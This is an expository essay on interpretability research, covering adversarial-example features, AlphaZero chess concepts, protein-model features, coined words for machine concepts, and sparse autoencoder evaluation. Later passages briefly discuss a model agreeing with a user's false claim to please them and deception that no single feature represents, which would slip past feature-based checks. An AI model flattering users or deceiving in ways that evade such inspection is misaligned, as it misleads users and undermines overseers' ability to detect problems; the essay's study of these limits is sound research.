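Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when pixel changes too small for people to notice make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat, the classifier is responding to patterns that really do go with cats, although people can't see them. Researchers had known about these adversarial examples for several years, and earlier work mostly treated them as flaws in the classifiers.

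They use "feature" for a property of the image, not for a unit inside the network. Formally, it is a function $f$ that gives each image $x$ a number. If the label $y$ is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, a feature is useful when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful when it still goes with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$:

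$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture makes $f$ equal to 1 on 90% of cats and −1 on the rest, and the reverse on dogs. If cats are labelled 1 and dogs −1, the average of $f$ times the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the texture is useful. If an invisible change to the image can always reverse $f$, the average under the worst such change is −1, so the texture isn't robust.

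To test whether such patterns are enough for classifying images, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, for example, a dog, altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so its labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

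| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with targets chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking because the visible features there point to the wrong class. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learned what dogs look like would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. With random targets, by contrast, the alterations could also have added faint traces of visible cat features, and Gabriel Goh found that these can account for a small part of the accuracy.

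Different networks also seem to rely on the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images altered to fool one classifier. The better a type of network learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for that classifier fooled ordinary networks of the same type.

These were image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and the experiment shows only that the invisible patterns carry information about those classes. A feature that responds to such a pattern may still stand for something familiar. For example, a unit that responds to a texture people can't see, but affects only whether the network labels an image "cat", might stand for cats.

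### Real properties or artefacts?

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise and have words for, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The paper contrasts these with dataset artefacts, which predict the label in one collection of images but have no connection with the animal. The accuracies in the table can't rule out artefacts, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones.

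*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses a stricter test to dispute that these patterns are real features. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images use predictive patterns in the data, while others are "adversarial bugs" that exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged the second kind, citing perturbations constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that don't fool other networks and can't be used to train a good classifier. So fooling a network is poor evidence that the network has detected something real. The evidence is better if a second network can learn from the pattern and then do well on new images, and better still if those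 images come from a different collection.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that someone else can be taught it and then use it to solve new problems.

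AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred continuation always scored at least as high:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

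Here $z_t^+$ is the network's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, favours directions with few non-zero entries. The inequality is reversed when AlphaZero avoids something instead of seeking it. The researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

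Most of the resulting directions were useless, so they filtered them twice:

1. **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that exemplified a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more from them than from random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
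2. **Is it new?** They collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a direction only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The second filter shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which doesn't mean that no person has the concept. The researchers therefore recruited four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles about the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages and design imply these numbers of puzzles:

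| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The researchers had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so the players may have improved because they learned what AlphaZero's moves are like in general, or because the later puzzles were easier. The earlier version of AlphaZero gives better evidence about particular concepts, because the researchers compared it with a version trained on random positions.

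One example shows how hard it is to tell whether a concept is new. AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it at once. The pawn's new position later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Provoking a weakness with a bishop and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies partly in planning the sacrifice, and they suggest more generally that AlphaZero treats different concepts as relevant to a position than people do. They count new connections between existing concepts as new knowledge. They have good candidates under that definition, but much weaker evidence for concepts that people couldn't build from ones they already have.

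### Protein features that match no database entry

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. *InterPLM* (2024) reports that one of these models, ESM-2, has coherent features that match no existing annotation in the databases where biologists record what parts of proteins are and do.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, used features from a protein language model to find at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies parts of proteins by their shape. In these cases, a feature was active on a protein that had a recognisable structure but no entry recording it. They checked their features by computer, without laboratory experiments, comparing them with more than 20 sources of annotations and aligning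 the three-dimensional structures of the regions that activated each feature.

A missing CATH entry is a new instance of a known category, so it doesn't show that a feature stands for something unfamiliar. But some features responded to finer patterns than the databases record, including parts of a protein's known units. The researchers also looked at unannotated proteins from environmental samples, and 615 of their 10,240 latents (6%) picked out regions of consistently similar structure. A feature that responds to the same shape across many proteins plausibly represents that shape, even if nobody has named it.

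A feature can also seem to have a clear biological meaning and then do less well on new data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, reported a feature for prophages, which are viral genes that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some, it was active just where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on the same model. Nobody could have tested an unfamiliar feature this way, because there would have been no list of right answers to check it against.

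### New words for machine concepts

If a model has concepts that people lack, people could name them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts and for human concepts that machines don't share. They think familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. Researchers might label a neuron "sentiment" if it mostly tracks whether a review is positive, but a new word would remind them that it could differ from sentiment in ways nobody has found yet.

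One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any idea. Hewitt and colleagues reply that describing a house every time instead of saying "house" would be tedious and make it harder to form new combinations such as "houseboat". This is a good reason to have a word once people understand the concept, but a new word doesn't explain anything by itself.

Their method adds one word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, leaving every other weight unchanged. In one trial, they collected several answers by Google's Gemma to each question and had Gemma score them. They trained the new word so that asking for an answer with the quality it named led to the kind of answer Gemma scored highest. The word then stood for what Gemma scores as a good answer. Asked for a tiramisu recipe with a great deal of this quality, Gemma wrote effusively.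 Asked for one with the opposite quality, it refused, although the training hadn't included the opposite. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple properties of answers. They also asked the model, a small version of Gemma 3, what each new word meant, and checked each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. In the table, 100% means that the answers differed from the model's normal answers as much as the training examples do.

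| Property | New word | The model's description of it | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an earlier informal trial, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't expect it to mean "brief". That may be too strong, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing.

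Most of these words stand for properties that people chose and already understand, so they mainly show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. A better candidate for a machine concept is the property "more probable, according to Gemini, than a reference answer", which one of the words was trained to mean. People can define this property but probably couldn't recognise it by reading an answer. When the prompt used the new word, 67% of the model's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead.

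None of these words names a feature that researchers had found inside a model and failed to label. To name such a feature, researchers could steer a model with an unlabelled latent, train a new word on the resulting text, and ask the model to describe the word. If putting that description in a prompt had the same effect as steering with the latent, the description would be a useful first guess at the latent's content.

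### What would show that an unlabelled feature has a content?

None of Harding's three criteria requires people to have a word for what a feature represents. To test for information, researchers could show people some of the texts that activate a latent and ask them to pick out others. If they succeed but can't explain how, the latent tracks something that people can learn to recognise. Success wouldn't be enough to show that the latent represents it, though, because people could also learn to spot the full stops and first tokens that produce massive activations.

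We can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the effects fit what its examples have in common. Schut and colleagues did this with known chess themes and found that pushing AlphaZero's activations towards the direction for a theme made it solve more puzzles about that theme. Running the same test on the new directions, with puzzles that were not used to find them, would show whether AlphaZero relies on them.

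To show that a feature can misrepresent something, researchers need an independent way to tell when it is wrong. With proteins, they can check the structure. If a feature that normally responds to a certain shape is active on a protein without that shape, and the model then makes predictions that would be right if the protein had it, the feature has misrepresented the protein. Chess allows a similar check, because a plan can turn out to lose. Ordinary text seldom does, so it would be harder to show that a language model's feature stands for something people have no word for.

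### How much remains unlabelled?

A dictionary can leave part of a model's activity unexplained, either because the autoencoder fails to reconstruct it or because nobody knows what the latents that reconstruct it stand for. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unreconstructed. *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that folds proteins, reports 9% for an autoencoder trained on a version of the model that predicts what proteins do. The two figures come from very different models, so they don't show how much the method has improved.

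The dictionary reconstructs far more of the protein model's activity than the researchers labelled. They compared its latents with more than 9,000 known biological concepts, using 100,000 annotated proteins. Only 13.7% of the latents in use matched a concept well enough to get a label, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled latents respond to a few amino acids in each member of a protein family or in each copy of a known unit.

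The other 86% needn't stand for anything unfamiliar. Some may be mixtures or noise, and others may match concepts that biologists have but the database doesn't record. A labelled latent could also stand for something slightly different from its label, which is Hewitt and colleagues' worry about "sentiment". Conversely, only 19 of the 69 known types of active site, the part of an enzyme where a reaction takes place, had a latent of their own.

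Automated labels can't provide a comparable figure for language models, because nearly every latent gets a label. Unreconstructed variance isn't a good measure of what is missing either, since it depends on the size of the activity and not on its effects. Even a small part of the activation that the autoencoder leaves out could change the model's answer.

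## Do the kinds belong to the network or to the method that finds them?

A sparse autoencoder divides an activation in one way, and a larger or smaller autoencoder may divide the same activation differently. For example, one autoencoder might have a single latent for an object, while another covers the same activity with two latents for properties. Whether the feature corresponds to an object or a property would then depend on the autoencoder.

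### Properties, objects or memorised cases

Take an image network that has to name the object in a picture: a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube. At one layer, its activation has one number for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (1 for a cube, −1 for an egg), so a red cube is (1, 1). A latent's output can't be negative, so a dictionary of properties needs four latents. A dictionary of object types also needs four:

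| Dictionary | Its directions | How it writes a red cube | Active latents | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), cube (0, 1), egg (0, −1) | 1 × red + 1 × cube | 2 | 2 |
| Object types | red cube (0.71, 0.71), and so on | 1.41 × red cube | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty favours the one with latents for object types. If we study the network on only twenty pictures, which also differ in details such as how furry the object is, a larger dictionary with twenty latents can memorise them all, using one latent for each picture. It then captures the details too, with still only one latent active at a time.

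A small dictionary doesn't always have enough latents to give each combination of properties its own. With 30 colours and 30 shapes, there are 60 properties but 900 combinations. As a dictionary grows, its latents may therefore change from properties such as "red" to types such as "red cube", and then to individual pictures. All of these are concepts on Chalmers's list, but the line between concepts and propositions also moves. Representing that the red thing is a cube takes two latents in the dictionary of properties but only one in the dictionary of types.

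The network stays the same throughout, so we can ask which description matches what its later layers do. Suppose we show it a red pyramid, a shape it has never seen, and shift the activation from red to blue. If the later layers use colour separately from shape, the network should now treat the pyramid as blue. If the network has only learned four separate types, we have no reason to expect this. The autoencoder's loss doesn't test for this.

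### Latents that split and merge

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for these changes in real dictionaries. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar direction.

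Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more) in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing something.

The other latents did have a close match. Adding one of these usually made the reconstructions worse, because they then included the same thing twice, so the researchers replaced the matches with them instead. Sometimes one latent in the smaller dictionary had split into several narrower ones in the larger. In other cases, a latent in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as the "red cube" direction above has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "cube".

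To see whether large dictionaries contain many such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It expressed each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

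These parts explain only 55% of the variance of the directions. The result shows that a latent for an individual can be largely a combination of properties that a smaller dictionary would list separately, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, but they studied only two models and no dictionary as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

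The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the largest Sonnet dictionary, so it could also be a combination, perhaps of "bridge", "San Francisco" and "tourist attraction". If so, the evidence about its content would still hold, because the later layers responded to the direction as they would to the bridge. But we would have less reason to think that Sonnet has a single unit for the bridge.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

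A network with random weights has no concepts or beliefs, so a good test for features should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and then used the labels to predict which tokens activate each latent.

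In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector for each token, even for a repeated token, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Text already has sparse structure, because any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network can pass this structure on. Suppose the input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few directions, the columns of $D$, with strengths $\mathbf{z}$. After a layer with random weights $W$, we have

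$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z}) = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but their strengths are the same and few are active at once, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the activations even sparser in small simulations. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes.

Most latents in the random networks respond to only one or a few different tokens. One is active on "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. Another is active on "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. In the trained models, latents respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these latents still have accurate labels. The average label score does not show this difference between the two sets of latents.

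These latents carry information about the text, but no training has given them a function. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate a latent could call "trainers" one of the network's concepts, when it reflects the text and the autoencoder. The better evidence for concepts in Sonnet is much harder to explain this way. A network that only passes on words would not have one feature that responds to the bridge in six languages, or one that tracks whether a function called "bar" adds its inputs.

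### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder instead. They made three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change, but training can still adjust what activates each latent.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with their random starting points.
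- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training can adjust only its threshold and its direction.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. For probing, they picked the single latent that best indicated something about a text, such as its language or its sentiment, and measured how accurately it did so. Guessing would be right half the time. For editing, they replaced some of the latents active on "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French, and the score averages success at both. These are the results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents:

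| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automated labels scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

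Korznikov and colleagues say that the handicapped versions match the trained one, but they compare it with whichever handicapped version did best on each test. No single handicapped version comes close to it on every test. Across all their settings, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

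Training can also change the soft-frozen directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Training can therefore give it a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. This version can learn a lot about the model's features, so its good scores don't show that random directions would be enough.

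In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the editing test could hardly have shown any dictionary to be better than another. The fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51–0.53 and the handicapped ones 0.48–0.52. One of the handicapped autoencoders explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485.

Another experiment, using synthetic data, is more worrying for autoencoders because the researchers knew the true features. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, one for each feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common,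 the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

So even if a network is built from definite features, a dictionary that reconstructs its activations well may contain few of them. Real features may be easier or harder to find than the ones in this experiment, which occurred independently of each other. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a reason to abandon autoencoders. They recommend training the handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting the difference in scores on each test.

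### Controlling false discoveries

With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to deal with this. For each latent, the method generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label.

Enkhbayar tried this on the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative. A classifier then had to predict the mark from the real and fake latents together. If it gives latent $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and the fake version the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the latent's score is

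$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least some margin $t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many beat their fakes by that margin through luck. To keep false discoveries to about 10%, one chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

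This left 129 latents, of which, on average, at most about 13 should be false discoveries. The guarantee is approximate because the method modelled the latents' values as a bell curve, but most latents are zero most of the time.

The test can't show that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, which is how Enkhbayar describes them. A good latent for the Golden Gate Bridge would fail it, because the bridge has nothing to do with whether a review is positive. Passing the test also doesn't show that Pythia uses a latent. A random latent from a frozen encoder could pass if it happened to track sentiment. The method guards against chance correlations with one label, but it doesn't show whether a dictionary's latents are the network's own units.

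### What a network may do without features

These experiments leave open whether a network has a definite set of features. Researchers agree that networks represent *many* things as directions. A much stronger view is that a complete list of such directions, each with a meaning people can understand, would describe everything important that a network does. This is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis. Few people defend it explicitly, but anyone who hopes to make a model safe by checking every feature must assume something like it.

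The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked a similar idea about minds in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. He argued that a system can know something tacitly, through how it is disposed to behave, without any internal state that represents what it knows. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting an inner picture of the board. The player still has to choose a move on the inner board, which is much the same problem. At some point, some process must find moves without consulting a further representation of how to do it.

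Likewise, saying that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature doesn't explain how the feature recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to letters or to grammar, and the process that detects these needn't contain further features that people could label.

AlphaZero is a more extreme example. It may choose one move over another because it searched through many continuations and that move did better on average. The choice is represented somewhere, but there may be no state that represents the *reason* for it. However, much of this search happens outside AlphaZero's neural network, and nobody has found such a search inside a language model. The example shows that a system can behave in complex ways without a feature that represents its reason, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the networks whose features researchers label.

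Goals may also be tacit, as they may be in the Sokoban network. Many animals behave in ways that tend to maximise the number of their descendants, but few, if any, represent this as a goal. If many small habits in a language model similarly added up to deception without the model representing deception, a search for a deception feature would find nothing. Such a search can still reveal deception that the model does represent, so it is better at finding problems than at ruling them out.

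Some features could be real and still hard to label. Computer programs often keep a count of how many times they have repeated a step. A network might have a similar feature, which would stand for nothing in the text and make sense only to someone who understands the procedure it belongs to.

### Context, component and surface features

If dictionaries keep splitting as they grow, the reason could lie in the data. Brill (2024), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, pictures all possible inputs as points on a grid with very many dimensions, and links neighbouring points when the same rule gives the right output for both. The linked points form clusters, such as all the inputs that call for writing French. This leads to a different way of sorting features:

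- **Context features** identify which cluster an input belongs to. Researchers have found neurons for French text, for code in the language Go and for US patent documents.
- **Component features** locate the input within its cluster, like coordinates on a map. An example is the position of a day in the week, which some models represent as a circle in two dimensions.
- **Surface features** depend on the form of the input or on superficial patterns in it. Brill suggests that the invisible patterns behind adversarial examples belong here, and also puts some mathematical operations in this group, because they don't depend on facts about the world.

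Brill assumes that the occupied points on the grid are random, which allows the use of results from percolation theory, the mathematics of how random points join into clusters. Near the threshold at which one giant cluster forms, the number of clusters of size $s$ is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$, so clusters ten times as large are about 316 times as rare. Large clusters also contain smaller ones, which contain smaller ones still. A bigger dictionary would then keep finding finer context features, as Leask and colleagues observed, and no dictionary size would be a natural stopping point.

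The model also predicts that component features need about four dimensions each, so a dictionary of single directions would split each one across several directions. All the component features of one cluster should be active together, and those of different clusters at different times. Researchers could look for groups of latents with this pattern, but Brill reports no experiments.

This scheme doesn't replace Chalmers's. A context feature for flattering text could represent flattery or help to produce it, and the scheme doesn't distinguish beliefs from goals. But it suggests that some divisions come from the data rather than from the network or the autoencoder, so different networks trained on the same data should share them.

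### Can several decompositions be right?

Williams and colleagues think there is no single correct way to divide up a network, a view called explanatory pluralism. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which of these is the real level. One explanation of behaviour may treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Pluralism implies that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what a network does, and that the best choice may depend on whether they want to control its outputs or detect deception.

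Two descriptions of a network can both be right when one explains how the network does what the other describes. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). They checked every possible input and concluded that the network's MLP multiplies certain sines and cosines. Later work found that the MLP does this multiplication by approximating an integral.

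The descriptions of the eggs and cubes are also useful for different purposes. Someone who wants to predict what the network does with a new shape needs the properties, while someone checking that it behaves safely can test each of the four object types, if the network treats all objects of one type alike. Even memorised cases can be the right unit for facts that follow no rule, such as celebrities' birthdays.

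A pluralist can still reject some decompositions. The properties and the object types predict different results for the red pyramid, so at most one of them is right about that case. Good results on current tests are only weak evidence for a decomposition, since dictionaries with random parts also do fairly well on some of them. A pluralist can also accept that "red" and "red cube" are both good labels and still say that a particular latent stands for neither, because the network responds to changes in it as it would to noise.

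### Does the interpreter choose the propositions?

Propositional attitudes raise a further problem, because we usually ascribe beliefs and desires together. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim. It may believe the claim and want to be accurate, or it may disbelieve it and want to please the user. Both explanations fit the answer equally well.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, raises this problem for Chalmers's proposal of thought logging, in which a system would use facts about how a network works to list the network's attitudes over time. The argument draws on the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. On Davidson's view, people have whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what they do, but several incompatible sets may do this equally well. The contents of a thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices,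 and there might be no single right log. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or reject the view that attitudes are whatever makes the best sense of a system.

Experiments on activations can supply some of these constraints. If a model's activations still mark the user's claim as false while the model agrees with it, and the model later uses the true answer in a calculation, it becomes much less plausible that the model believes the claim. The researcher still has to decide first that a direction marks truth rather than what is correct to say in the situation, but that choice is narrower, and further experiments can inform it.

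Others doubt that propositions are a natural unit for networks. Chalmers points out that a system believing *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete log would be infinite. He suggests limiting it to active judgements or to the most significant attitudes. Critics see a deeper problem in that a log of beliefs would treat two different networks as the same if one stored the answer to "*p* or *q*" in its weights and the other stored only *p* and worked out the rest when asked. The two could fail in different circumstances. Chalmers does propose recording the mechanism behind each attitude where possible, which would distinguish them.

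Even human thought isn't obviously made of propositions. People can describe a pain in the toe or a mental image of a picnic table in a statement, but the statement seems to leave out most of the experience. The best reason to keep using propositions may be practical. People who worry about AI systems usually worry that some statement is true, such as "this system plans to deceive us", so somebody has to connect such statements to what happens inside the network, whatever its natural units are.

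### Could a language model sort features by kind?

Language models already write most feature labels, so researchers could also use one to sort features into concepts, dispositions, propositions and attitudes. They would have to give it both the texts that activate each feature and the effects of strengthening or removing the feature.

To check its answers, researchers would need features whose kind they already know, preferably from experiments that have narrowed down the possibilities. People's judgements of the same evidence wouldn't be enough, because people could make the same mistakes. The Othello network's directions for squares could serve as examples of propositions. The separate directions for harmfulness and refusal could serve as examples of a judgement and a cause of behaviour. Attitudes are the hardest to include, because the only check on the hidden beliefs in Cooney's experiment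 was the models' written reasoning.

Features from random networks are certainly not beliefs or goals, so researchers could use them to estimate how often the sorter is wrong. Suppose it classifies 8% of a trained model's latents as attitudes, but also 5% of those from a random copy. If it makes mistakes at the same rate on both, about five in every eight of the trained model's latents that it classifies as attitudes are probably misclassified. Researchers could also run the sorter on dictionaries of several sizes. One dictionary might have a single latent for a person where another has several latents for properties. If the same change to the activations still has the same effect on the model's answers, the effect belongs to the network and the division into latents belongs to the dictionary.

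The answer key would still depend on a theory of representation. Chalmers and Ramsey would disagree about many features, just as they would about a thermostat. The key should therefore record what activates each feature and what changing the feature does, so that people with different theories can classify the same results in their own terms.
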